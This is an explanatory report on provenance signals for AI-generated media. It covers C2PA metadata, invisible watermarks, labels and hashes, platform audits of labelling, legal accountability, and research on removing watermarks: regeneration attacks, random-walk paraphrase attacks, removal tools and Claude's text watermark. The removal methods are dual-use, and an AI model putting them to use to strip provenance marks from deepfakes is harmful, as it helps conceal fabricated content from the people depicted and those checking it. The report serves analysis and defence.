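# Who is accountable when the marks showing where content came from are removed

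## What signals can show where a piece of content came from?

Content provenance is the history of a digital file: what made it, with which tools, and how people changed it afterwards. Cameras have written part of that history into photographs for decades, as a date, a device name and sometimes a location. Legislators began to regulate provenance once AI systems could produce pictures, voices and video that viewers cannot reliably tell from recordings. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), a Microsoft report, lists laws in the EU, China, South Korea and California that require some kind of mark on such output.

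A provenance signal is anything attached to a file, or derived from it, that indicates what made the file or how. The four kinds in common use are signed metadata, invisible watermarks, visible labels, and hashes stored outside the file. Users remove these signals on purpose, platforms destroy them by accident, and the unmarked copy may then do harm. Those who might be accountable for that harm are the developer whose system made the content, the platform that carried it, the person who removed the signal, and the seller of the removal tool.

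An invented example shows how these parties differ. A user has a commercial video generator make a clip of a real woman confessing to fraud. The company's system marks the clip with signed metadata, an invisible watermark and a small logo in the corner. The user runs the clip through a free removal tool and posts it on a social platform. The platform re-encodes the upload, compressing it again into its own format. Other users repost it, the woman's employer sees it, and she loses her job.

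### Signed metadata

Ordinary metadata has no protection, so anyone can change the date in a photograph's Exif fields, the standard camera data. Signed metadata adds protection through cryptography. Its main standard is Content Credentials, developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body under the Linux Foundation. C2PA's technical specification (2026) sets out the procedure.

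When the generator finishes the clip, its software writes a set of short statements, called assertions, recording that a generative model created the file, which product did so, and when. One assertion must be the "hard binding". To make it, the software runs the video data through a cryptographic hash function, which produces a short code that changes completely if any bit of the data changes. The software then gathers references to all the assertions into a single claim and signs the claim with the company's private key. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which the software embeds in the video file.

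A validator, the program that checks a manifest, recomputes the hash of the video data. A mismatch means the file has changed since signing. The validator then tests the signature, which fails if anyone has altered the claim, and checks the certificate that ties the key to a named signer. An intact manifest with a sound signature counts as Valid. It counts as Trusted only if the certificate also traces back to an authority on a trust list, such as the one C2PA maintains. An unvetted signer can therefore still produce a Valid manifest. Anyone can run these checks on a free public website.

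A Trusted result establishes only that the named signer made these statements about this exact file, and that neither the statements nor the file has changed since. In a white paper, C2PA (2025) disclaims any judgement on whether the statements are true. Under the specification, the signer stands behind only the assertions that it lists as its own. Details that a person typed in belong on a separate list of "gathered" assertions, which the specification does not attribute to the signer. In the example, the company would vouch that its model made the clip, but would not vouch for a title like "Leaked confession" that the user had added.

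The manifest does not have to name the user. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) describes this as a gap between what provenance records provide and what forensic investigators need, and proposes hiding a user identifier in the content itself.

### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is part of the content itself, so deleting the metadata does not remove it. An encoder makes changes too small for a person to notice in pixels, sound samples or word choice, and a matching decoder looks for the pattern. Among the image schemes in the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), Tree-Ring alters the random noise from which an image model starts, Stable Signature retrains the part of the model that draws the final picture, and Google DeepMind's SynthID uses one neural network to write the mark and another to read it. None of these schemes holds much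 data. Tree-Ring carries a single bit, which records whether the mark is present. StegaStamp, another academic scheme, carries about 100 bits, which is enough for an identifying number but far too little for a manifest.

Reading a watermark requires the right decoder, and Young and colleagues classify watermarks by who has access to one. Only a small group, such as the developer's staff, can read a private watermark. Licensed partners such as journalists or platforms can also read a restricted one, and anyone can read a public one. Public access can help attackers, who can keep altering a file until the detector no longer reacts. OpenAI, which puts both Content Credentials and SynthID into its images, has nevertheless opened a verification tool to the public.

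A detected watermark is evidence that a particular company's system handled the content. Detection relies on a statistical match, whereas a signature check is exact. The watermark also doesn't show how much the system did. Young and colleagues describe a case in which an attacker uses an AI tool to make one trivial edit to a genuine photograph. The tool correctly adds its mark, and a crude checker then presents the whole photograph as AI-made. OpenAI is careful to say that a positive result from its own checker means that its tools "processed" the file.

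### Visible labels

A visible label is a notice or logo that tells the viewer the content is AI-made. European law separates it from machine-readable signals. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), "marking" means embedding a signal that makes the artificial origin detectable, while "labelling" means the notice a person sees. Under the EU's AI Act, providers (the Act's word for developers) must mark content, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority and for more than private purposes, must label deepfakes and some published text, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary compliance guide. The Code supplies an optional EU icon in three variants.

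The only advantage of a label is that everyone can read it. It is the weakest of the signals as proof, because anyone can paste a logo onto genuine footage, and novices can remove one with tools that are easy to find. A downloaded video keeps a logo drawn into its frames but loses a notice that the platform displayed beside it.

### Hashes kept outside the file

The fourth kind of signal is a code computed from the content and stored in a database, which leaves the file unchanged. Codes from other files can later be compared with it. A cryptographic hash, which C2PA uses for its hard binding, finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, often called a fingerprint, stays nearly the same when an image is resized or recompressed, because it is computed from a simplified version of the picture. Platforms already compare uploads with lists of such hashes to catch known illegal images.

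Anyone who holds a copy of the content can compute a hash, but only someone with access to the list can look for a match. A match shows that two files are the same or very similar, but it shows origin only if the keeper of the list recorded it. A developer could do that by logging a fingerprint of everything its system makes, which the EU Code lists as an optional measure. In the example, the removal tool could not reach such a log on the company's servers, so the user would have to alter the picture until its fingerprint no longer matched. False matches also occur, and Young and colleagues recommend that a person review each candidate.

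### Ordinary handling, and the way back to lost metadata

None of the signals needs an enemy to fail. The table gives the usual effect of three everyday operations.

| Signal | Screenshot or screen recording | Re-encoding by a platform | Cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Lost, because the result is a new file | Usually lost; if it stays, the hash no longer matches | Lost or mismatched, unless the editor supports Content Credentials and signs the change |
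| Invisible watermark | Usually survives | Usually survives | Depends on the scheme and on how much remains |
| Logo inside the picture | Survives | Survives | Lost if it sat near the edge |
| Cryptographic hash | No match | No match | No match |
| Perceptual hash | Usually a near match | Usually a near match | Near match after a small crop |

Some watermarks survive ordinary editing very reliably, though deliberate removal is a harder test. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports detection rates above 99% for SynthID's image watermark after common edits and above 90% for Stable Signature after a 90% crop.

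Watermarks tend to last longer than metadata, so engineers use the watermark to recover the metadata. *Durable Content Credentials*, by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes the standard, describes how this works. When the content is created, the developer stores a copy of the signed manifest online and hides a short identifier in the content that indicates where the copy is. If the metadata is later removed, a checker can read the identifier and fetch the manifest.

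That leaves an opening for fraud, because somebody could copy the identifier from one image into another and so borrow its manifest. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) explains the safeguard. The signed manifest also holds a fingerprint of the original, a list of numbers written φ_ref, which a neural network computes from the image. Its designers trained the network so that recompression, small crops and changes of brightness barely move the numbers, while a change in what the image depicts moves them a lot. The checker computes the same numbers, φ_q, for the image in hand and accepts the manifest only if the distance between the two lists is small enough:

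‖φ_q − φ_ref‖ ≤ R

where R is a fixed tolerance. A fingerprint can also do the finding when no watermark is left, if someone searches the whole database for a near match.

Recovering a manifest this way gives weaker evidence than it seems to. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifest, watermark and fingerprint checks and found that 20 justify high confidence. In all 20, either the manifest is still attached and its hash matches, or the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. Re-encoding a video changes its bits, so the hash no longer matches and neither condition is met. The recovered manifest may well be the right one, but Young and colleagues would show such a result only to forensic investigators, not to the general public. So even if the woman's clip had kept its watermark, the platform's routine compression would have prevented a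 high-confidence result.

### Why a missing signal proves so little

A valid signal is evidence of where a file came from, though it could be forged, while a missing signal is evidence of almost nothing. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) uses the result "No Content Credentials found" both for files that never had credentials and for files that lost them. The first group is enormous. C2PA began certifying products in June 2025 and had certified 54, from 31 companies, by May 2026. Young and colleagues expect most files to return no provenance result until the standard spreads. People who run open-source generators on their own computers can also leave out the marks.

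Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the AI-made videos in circulation still have a readable signal and 2% of genuine videos carry credentials from a camera. A missing signal then multiplies the odds that a video is AI-made by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. A viewer who thought a video was 50% likely to be AI-made should lower that to 48%, a change hardly worth checking for. If 90% of genuine videos carried credentials instead, a missing signal would multiply the odds by 0.90/0.10, or nine, and the viewer should move from 50% to 90%.

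A missing mark is informative only when nearly all honest files are marked. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) makes this argument against relying on signed metadata to deter removal. Checkers would have to treat unmarked files as suspect, which requires provenance tools on all content, synthetic or not, and a fairly centralised environment without adversaries, which does not exist. Young and colleagues also point to people who film human rights abuses on whatever device they have, and whose footage would look suspicious without a credential. C2PA's advice to treat unmarked content cautiously is reasonable for a publisher, but it gives no grounds for concluding that a given file is fake or real.

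An empty result from a checking tool calls for the same caution. OpenAI's tool finds a signal only if OpenAI's systems processed the file and a supported signal remains, so a file with no result could still have come from any other generator. One missing signal also doesn't rule out another. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for software developers, includes a sample response with a trusted C2PA manifest and no detected watermark for the same image. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, complains that fact-checkers have to try one company's detector after another. Signatories to the EU Code have until 2 February 2027 to offer a common way to check. If the employer of the woman in the example had checked the clip, the result would have been the same as for a genuine phone recording.

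### Four ways of being held to account

Being "accountable" can mean four different things in law, and a party may escape one while facing another.

A regulator can fine a company for breaching a public duty even if nobody proves a loss. The AI Act's marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and to systems already on the market by then since 2 December. Young and colleagues give the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher. In the example, the woman would receive none of that money, and because the generator did mark its clip, the regulator would have to decide whether the marks were good enough.

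To be compensated, she would have to sue for civil damages, identify a defendant, and show that this defendant wronged her and so caused her loss. A provenance signal could help her prove which system made the clip, but it would not by itself identify the user.

The state prosecutes crimes. A prosecutor has to meet a higher standard of proof than in a civil case and usually has to show what the accused knew or intended. This makes it easier to prosecute the user who ordered the false confession than the seller of the removal tool.

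According to IPTC, the EU Code has signatories forbid users, in their terms of service, from deliberately removing metadata from AI-generated content. If the company behind the generator in the example had such a term, it could close the user's account or sue for breach of contract. The woman is not a party to those terms, so in most legal systems she could not enforce them.

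## Where do the signals get lost in ordinary use?

Journalists have tested how well provenance signals survive ordinary posting. They made images and videos with well-known AI tools, left every mark in place, and uploaded the files as any user would.

### Field tests on the big platforms

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own app, on 30 September 2025. In October, The Washington Post made a video with Sora for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) and confirmed that the video's Content Credentials named OpenAI as the issuer and recorded the use of generative AI. Reporters then posted the video to eight platforms using the default settings, and all eight removed the Content Credentials. Only YouTube showed viewers any notice. It read "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI, and appeared in the video's description, where people see it only if they click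 through.

The test posted one clip once per platform, so it cannot give a failure rate. Still, all eight platforms lost the credentials at default settings, which suggests that routine processing removed them. YouTube's result also shows that a platform can label a post and still publish a file with no metadata. If someone downloads that file and posts it elsewhere, the new post starts without a signal.

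In a larger test, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. It reported on 23 October 2025 that the platforms had correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best with AI images, labelling 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, which poor coordination between companies is unlikely to explain.

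Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what Indicator posted, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved since October. The upload device also affected the result, likely because phones can convert a picture, or drop some of its metadata, before an app receives it.

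These figures probably overstate how well the platforms perform, because the files came from three large companies that have promised to mark their output, and the person posting them hid nothing.

### When the developer never attached a signal

Some files never carry a signal. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators. They gave each one a harmless prompt ("A PhD student") and a deepfake prompt, usually for a picture of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. Then they searched the resulting images, the companies' documentation and any public code for evidence of marks.

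Nineteen of the 50 systems used some machine-readable mark. Twelve embedded metadata, five of them in the C2PA format, and eight used an invisible watermark. Google's Gemini used both. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own model in their own app marked the output, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems, most of which had built an app on somebody else's model. The model developer's mark was often missing from the output of those apps. Among ten systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, only two produced marked images, although several of the underlying models came from companies that watermark images elsewhere.

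The survey may have missed marks that a company neither disclosed nor made detectable. Some apps also had no download button, so the researchers had to save those images in other ways, which could have dropped metadata. Because the survey predates the AI Act's marking duty, its results are not evidence of a breach. The larger companies now look fairly consistent in marking their images. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label AI content under EU law, checked its test files before uploading them. The images from Meta, CapCut, Grok, Adobe, OpenAI and Runway, one from each, all had an AI marker in the metadata, and the OpenAI and Runway images also had SynthID.

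Sora 2 shows that it can be hard to establish whether a developer attached a signal at all. In its launch statement, OpenAI promised a visible watermark on every video at launch and C2PA metadata in "all Sora videos". One user checked downloads with the official C2PA tools and found metadata only in the videos without the visible watermark, which subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could download. But Weatherbed reported in The Verge article *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is* that every Sora clip contained the metadata. The Washington Post found the metadata in its own clip, but also reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the visible watermark nor the metadata.

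The conflicting results could both be right if the Post's clip came from a Pro account, or if OpenAI changed its export process between the tests. In December 2025 OpenAI told WBUR (2025), a Boston radio station, that downloaded videos included both signals. The gap in the developer version, at least, seems to have narrowed since, because *Drowning in AI Slop* found C2PA metadata, but no visible mark, in a Sora 2 video from OpenAI's developer site.

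The dispute affects how to interpret the audits. If the user's test was right, a platform that showed no label on an ordinary Sora download had no C2PA metadata to read, and the failure began with OpenAI.

### When the platform drops it

Platforms discarded metadata long before AI generators existed. Rijsbosch and colleagues give two reasons, bandwidth and privacy. Metadata adds to the size of every copy a platform sends. If a manifest took up 20 kilobytes, a picture viewed a billion times would add 20 terabytes of traffic. Publishing the location stored in a photograph could reveal a user's home address.

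Old processing software is a third reason. When a platform receives a picture, its software typically decodes the file into pixels, resizes them and writes several new files for different screens. Unless an engineer has set the software to copy the metadata, the new files contain only the picture. A copied C2PA manifest would fail its hash check, so the platform would have to write a new one that records the resizing, refers to the original and carries the platform's signature.

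Bandwidth and privacy are weak reasons for losing all provenance data. A platform could delete the location and keep the AI marker, or store the manifest once on its servers and send it only to people who ask. The engineering work is a better excuse, but it gets weaker the longer a company has had to do it. In 2024, more than a year before the Post's test, TikTok and LinkedIn said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video. Brendan Quinn, the managing director of IPTC, told Indicator that platforms "simply need the will to prioritize it".

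The companies have said little publicly about any of these reasons. A Google spokesperson told the Post that adoption would take time and that the work was continuing. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok declined to comment on the record about Indicator's October audit, but they did not dispute its findings and described labelling as a work in progress. Meta told Weatherbed that it was still implementing C2PA, while X pointed to its policy against deceptive AI media. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, an AI policy non-profit, asked companies with real technical obstacles to name them so that others could help.

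Some developers now plan for the loss of metadata. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this loss as the reason for adding SynthID watermarks to images, and the company extended the watermark to audio in July 2026. But a watermark that survives the upload helps only if the platform checks for it.

### When the platform has the signal and shows nothing

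Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity work at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without displaying it. Outsiders can't distinguish these platforms from ones that never checked.

In other cases the developer writes the signal in one format and the platform checks for another. IPTC (2026) used the March audit to work out which formats each platform reads. OpenAI and Google put the statement that a file is AI-made inside a C2PA manifest, though they follow different versions of the specification. Meta puts the same statement in an unsigned metadata tag that IPTC devised. The table lists three of the platforms and the generators whose files each one recognised.

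| Platform | OpenAI (C2PA) | Google (C2PA, more complex form) | Meta (IPTC tag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pinterest | Yes | No | Yes |
| Instagram | No | No | Some images |

This pattern explains why LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%. Each recognised two of the three generators, which would produce that score if Indicator posted about equally from each. Instagram's score is harder to excuse. Even if only a third of its 105 images came from Meta's generator, 15 labels would mean that Instagram missed more than half of the images made with its own parent company's tool.

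Neither side is plainly at fault for this kind of mismatch. Google followed the standard, while Pinterest built a reader that handled OpenAI's simpler version of it. IPTC recommends that generators write both the manifest and the tag, which would take developers little work and would have let all three platforms find at least one of them.

Some platforms have had a reason to make their labels less conspicuous. Weatherbed describes how Meta changed its "Made by AI" tag on images to "AI Info" after photographers complained. They objected because Photoshop attaches Content Credentials automatically and Meta was labelling their retouched photographs as AI-made. A vaguer label avoids that error but gives the viewer less information about a picture that really is synthetic.

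### When a user removes it

OpenAI made the Sora logo move around the frame so that it would be harder to crop out. Within days of the release, 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* found about half a dozen websites offering to erase it. All three that 404 Media tested did so within seconds. In *OpenAI's Sora*, a report for the news-rating company NewsGuard, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) tested a free tool that removed the logo in about four minutes. It left a slight blur, which they thought an unsuspecting viewer could miss.

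Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at Berkeley, told 404 Media that this was predictable, since people had released removers for earlier generators within hours. He and Rachel Tobac, who runs a security company, still thought watermarks were worth keeping. When NewsGuard asked how easily people could remove the logo, OpenAI did not address the question but said it could trace videos back to Sora with internal image and audio search tools. Those tools do not depend on the logo, so OpenAI may be able to identify a clip as its own after a user has removed the logo, but outsiders cannot run the search.

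None of these tests shows how many circulating videos had passed through a removal site. Weatherbed mentions a TikTok clip with almost two million views and what looked like a blurred-out Sora logo, which is some evidence of removal. But a video with no logo or blur may never have had a logo, because Pro subscribers could download some videos without one. Selling unmarked output was already common among image generators. Nine of the 50 systems in the survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues put a visible mark on their images, and five of those let users avoid it by ticking a box or paying. When a customer pays for an unmarked file, the company that sold it is responsible for the missing logo, because the customer has removed nothing.

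Viewers may not understand the Sora logo even when it remains on a video. Rubinson and Chomnalez found three Sora videos that circulated as proof that police had pepper-sprayed Antifa protesters. All three still had the logo, but they drew millions of views, and many viewers seemed to believe them.

People often crop pictures to fit a post, which can also destroy signals without their meaning to. In July 2026 Meta released a public detector for its own invisible watermark. According to Hiru News' *Meta's AI detector fails on cropped AI images* (2026), Reuters tested the detector on 40 images from Meta's new generator, and it recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal, according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026).

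### Tracing a loss to the party behind it

Finding out where a signal disappeared requires three pieces of evidence: the file as the generator delivered it, the copy the platform published, and any notice the platform showed beside it. The Post's reporters had all three because they had made the video themselves. Somebody harmed by a clip usually has only the published copy and the post it appeared in. The woman in the example could see that her clip had no credentials, but she couldn't tell whether the user or the platform had removed them.

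Even the developer may not know why a signal is missing. In *C2PA not working on ChatGPT Images* (Hamza_Javed), a thread on OpenAI's support forum, a user reported that new ChatGPT images had no Content Credentials. The reply listed three possible explanations: OpenAI had not yet extended the feature to every image, the download method had affected the file, or something had stripped the metadata. OpenAI would be responsible in the first case but might not be in the third.

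A public detector would at least show whether an invisible watermark had survived. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for such tools at 13 companies whose products generate images, video or audio. Seven appeared to have none. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own company's generator. OpenAI's checker did not accept video that summer, according to EBU, so outsiders could not use it on a suspected Sora clip.

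Who is accountable depends on why the signal is missing. If the developer attached nothing, the platform can fairly say that it had nothing to read. If the platform deleted a valid manifest, the developer can produce the original file to show that it did its part. If their formats were incompatible, each can blame the other. If someone removed the signal deliberately, attention shifts to that user and the seller of the removal tool.

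More than one cause can also apply to the same file. In the example, the platform would probably have deleted the metadata anyway, so the user's removal of it made no difference to viewers. Removing the logo and the watermark did make a difference, because both would probably have survived the upload. The question of who caused the loss therefore has to be asked separately for each signal.

Platforms are changing how much of the labelling they do themselves. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in November that X was testing an automated way to detect and tag posts that may be AI-generated. In early December, by contrast, Instagram put more of the burden of labelling AI images and videos on the people who post them, according to *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026). Honest creators may well comply, but someone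 posting a fake confession has no reason to. The rule also makes it easier for Instagram to treat an unlabelled post as the user's failure, even when the file arrived with metadata that Instagram could have read.

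## How well do watermarks withstand deliberate removal?

An invisible watermark usually survives a platform's processing, so a user who wants to remove it has to attack it. The developer looks careless for relying on a mark that anyone can erase in a second, but the person who removes it deserves more of the blame if doing so takes rare skill.

### Detection as a statistical test

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pick each one from a set of likely candidates. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to mark this text. Before each pick, a random number generator splits the vocabulary into a favoured list and an unfavoured one, and the software nudges the model towards the favoured list. The preceding token determines the split, so a detector that has the rule can rebuild each list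 later and count the favoured tokens. The nudge has little effect where only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

A person who has never heard of the rule will still use favoured tokens by luck. The detector therefore measures how far the count exceeds what luck would produce:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of those tokens on the favoured list, and γ is the share expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus over chance, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the usual size of a chance fluctuation.

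In a 200-token passage with γ = 0.5, chance alone gives about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A count of 128 gives a z of 28/7.1, or about 4.0. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at 4, which unmarked text passes about three times in 100,000. Their marked passages of this length averaged about 160 favoured tokens, and the detector identified 98.4% of them. If somebody rewrites a marked passage until only 108 favoured tokens remain, z falls to about 1.1. Roughly 13% of unmarked passages would reach that value by chance, so the detector can no longer identify the text as marked.

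The attacker in this example evaded detection without removing every trace of the mark, because the rewrite pushed the score below the threshold. But the mark is easier to detect in longer text. If 54% of the tokens remain on the favoured list, as they did here, z is 1.1 over 200 tokens and 4.0 over 2,500. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) reported in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* that, after people thoroughly paraphrased marked text, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the mark at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

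Small edits do little to remove a watermark. Suppose all 1,000 tokens of a text come from the favoured lists, and an attacker who knows the rule replaces 200 of them. Each replacement can spoil two tokens, because it also changes the list for the next one. Even if every replacement does so, 600 favoured tokens remain, giving a z of 6.3, far above the threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that an attacker has to change at least a quarter of a long text.

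The same test works for images. A decoder reads a string of bits from the picture and compares it with the string the developer embedded. An unmarked picture matches about half the bits by chance, so a 100-bit mark with 70 correct bits gives a z of 4, and one with 53 gives 0.6. Researchers report the share of matching bits, called "bit accuracy", and an attack that lowers it to 50% has succeeded.

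### Attacks on image watermarks in 2026

Google DeepMind built SynthID to survive ordinary handling, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining SynthID*, but attackers have moved on to a stronger method. In a regeneration attack, a generative model that adds no watermark redraws the picture, keeping its content but replacing the fine detail that holds the mark. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark published in September, ranks regeneration among the most damaging attacks tested. Marks added to a finished picture were especially vulnerable, while those added during generation held up much better. Among the best was Gaussian Shading, an academic scheme that hides its bits in the random noise the model starts from.

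SynthID's image watermark belongs to the weaker group because a separate encoder adds it after generation. In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it in August on 20 pictures from Imagen 3, an older Google generator. They ran nine attacks on each picture, then used Google's Gemini assistant to check for the watermark. Eight attacks removed it from all 20 pictures. The ninth, a mild form of regeneration, removed it from none. All eight successful attacks degraded the pictures more than the ninth did, so removing the watermark still reduced image quality.

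That result counts against SynthID, but the sample is small, and 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%. Gemini's answer also shows only what an outsider can learn, and Google might find fainter traces with its own detector.

The attacker in Cao and colleagues' study had a public image model but could not query the detector and did not know which watermarking scheme the developer used. The faster of their two attacks took half a second per picture on one data-centre graphics card and used about 6 gigabytes of memory, which many consumer cards have. A gentler version of the slower attack still removed SynthID every time, leaving pictures with a structural similarity of 0.80 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Few people would probably notice that change in a social media feed. People without the expertise to design such an attack could still run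 one that somebody else has packaged.

Cao and colleagues also attacked nine academic schemes, using 100 marked pictures for each. Across the eight schemes that carry a string of bits, the average share of bits read correctly fell from almost 100% to 53%. Results for individual schemes ranged from 42% to 65%, so the attack worked a little less consistently than the average suggests. With a 100-bit mark, 65% would be three standard deviations above chance, which falls short of the threshold but would still strongly suggest a mark.

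The best-performing schemes look robust partly because of the attacks chosen to test them. Gaussian Shading did well in *WARP*, and in Cao and colleagues' tests two simple regeneration attacks left more than 98% of its bits readable. An attack designed for marks in the starting noise cut this to 32%. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) used the same attack on Gaussian Shading and three similar schemes. The attacker had only one marked image, and all four detectors failed.

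Oddly, the detectors scored the attacked pictures as less likely to be marked than almost any ordinary picture. Cao and colleagues, explaining a similar result for video, say that accuracy well below 50% means the attack has inverted the bits without erasing them. An accuracy of 32% is as far from chance as one of 68%, so a developer who checked for inverted marks could still find this one.

New designs do better against the attacks their designers tried. *SERUM* (2026) reports detection above 99% after four kinds of removal attack, about 90% after two heavier ones and 58% after the most destructive, with 1% of unmarked images wrongly flagged. Those tests date from March, so they do not cover the August attacks. Making a watermark harder to remove can also make it easier to forge. According to *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection*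 (2026), Gaussian Shading resists removal but is open to forgery, while Stable Signature has the opposite weakness. The paper reports that its own scheme achieved 99% success against removal and 96% against forgery, in tests run by the scheme's designers.

Someone can also destroy a mark without meaning to. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) shows that adding a second watermark can make the first undetectable, and that this takes no special skill. Young and colleagues warn that repeated marking raises the error rate, and they cite research in which ordinary AI editing broke watermarks built to resist distortion. A picture processed with two companies' tools in ordinary use could therefore lose the first company's mark.

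### Text marks and the market for removers

Text is harder to protect because it is easy to reword. Young and colleagues consider every text watermarking method vulnerable to paraphrase, whether by hand or with a tool.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced a text watermark for future Claude models, to comply with the EU's AI Act. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the method as a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When several next words are equally suitable, the method chooses between them using a secret key and the preceding few words instead of an ordinary random number. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, but that replacing every word will. The mark is also weak on short passages, factual statements and code, because the model has few free choices there, so T in the formula is small and z cannot grow large.

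Anthropic adds that it is arguable whether completely rewritten text is still AI-generated. That is fair if a person did the rewriting, but much less convincing if the user had another company's model paraphrase the text, which takes a few seconds and requires no removal tool.

Sellers of removal tools appeared within days. According to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026), one free project had collected more than 4,500 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub by 13 August. Nobody could verify that the tools worked, because Anthropic had not yet released a way to detect the mark. Many of them only strip metadata or hidden characters, which would leave Anthropic's watermark intact because it uses no hidden characters. A buyer may therefore believe the mark is gone when it is still there, which matters if a court later has to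 decide what the buyer intended.

### The contest and the theorems

Researchers had been breaking watermarks for several years before these tests. UnMarker was presented at a security conference in 2025 as an attack that works against any image watermark without access to the detector. When Cao and colleagues retested it, it removed SynthID from all 20 pictures but left an average of 92% of the bits readable across the eight academic schemes. They were promoting a rival attack, so they had a reason to find weaknesses in UnMarker, but they used the settings its designers had published.

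A public contest suggests that more than one team can remove watermarks from images with little loss of quality. "Erasing the Invisible", held with the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, challenged entrants to do this in two tracks. In the "beige-box" track, entrants knew the watermarking method but not its secret key, and in the "black-box" track they knew neither. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes the entry that won both tracks. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes the entry that placed fifth among 65 participants, which removed the marks from all 150 test images with little loss of quality.

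Two mathematical arguments from 2023 suggest that watermarks will remain vulnerable to removal. In one, Zhao and colleagues proved that regeneration, which redraws a picture, can remove any watermark that makes a limited change to the finished image. Roughly, a mark too faint for a person to notice is also faint enough for redrawing to remove. The proof does not cover marks that shape the picture from the start, and redrawing often blurs the image or loses detail.

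Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, made a much broader claim. They call a watermark "strong" if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly damaging the quality of the output. A "weak" watermark resists only a specified set of changes. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible, even if the developer keeps the detector secret, provided that the attacker has two things:

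- a way to judge whether an altered output is as good as the original;
- a way to make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that can lead, step by step, from any good output to any other.

The attacker makes a small change, keeps it if the output is still good, and repeats. Marked outputs are only a small fraction of good outputs, so a long enough random walk among good outputs will almost certainly end at an unmarked one. The time needed is proportional to 1/(1 − q), where q lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the more slowly the walk becomes independent of its starting point.

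Zhang and colleagues then tried the attack on three text watermarks, using a small open language model. Average z-scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the original texts only slightly better.

The theorem has limited implications for deepfakes because the attack preserves the output's quality but not necessarily its content. That is enough for a student who needs any good essay, but the user who made the false confession needs a video of that woman saying those words. A random walk that drifts to a different video is useless to that user, even if the video is equally well made. Regeneration is the greater threat in that case because it keeps the content.

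Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested whether the theorem's conditions hold in practice. They ran random-walk attacks of up to 1,000 steps on marked texts and asked other language models to match each result to its starting text. The models succeeded in all 4,555 tests, so the walks were far from losing their connection to the starting texts. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% against human opinion on a standard accuracy measure. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, or 10% when counting only cases where people confirmed that the text had kept its quality.

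This is good evidence that removal isn't always easy, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns what an attacker can do eventually. Matching a text to its source is also a different task from detecting a watermark in it. The results probably overstate how well watermarks hold up now. Zhang and colleagues predicted that their conditions would become easier to meet as models improved, and a judge built in 2026 should make fewer mistakes than one from early 2025. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that an attacker with a model as good as the marked one has no need to attack, since their own model can produce an unmarked answer.

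The table compares four attacks by what each requires.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Time | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, images | A public image model; no access to the detector | 0.5 to 10 seconds per image | Small but measurable |
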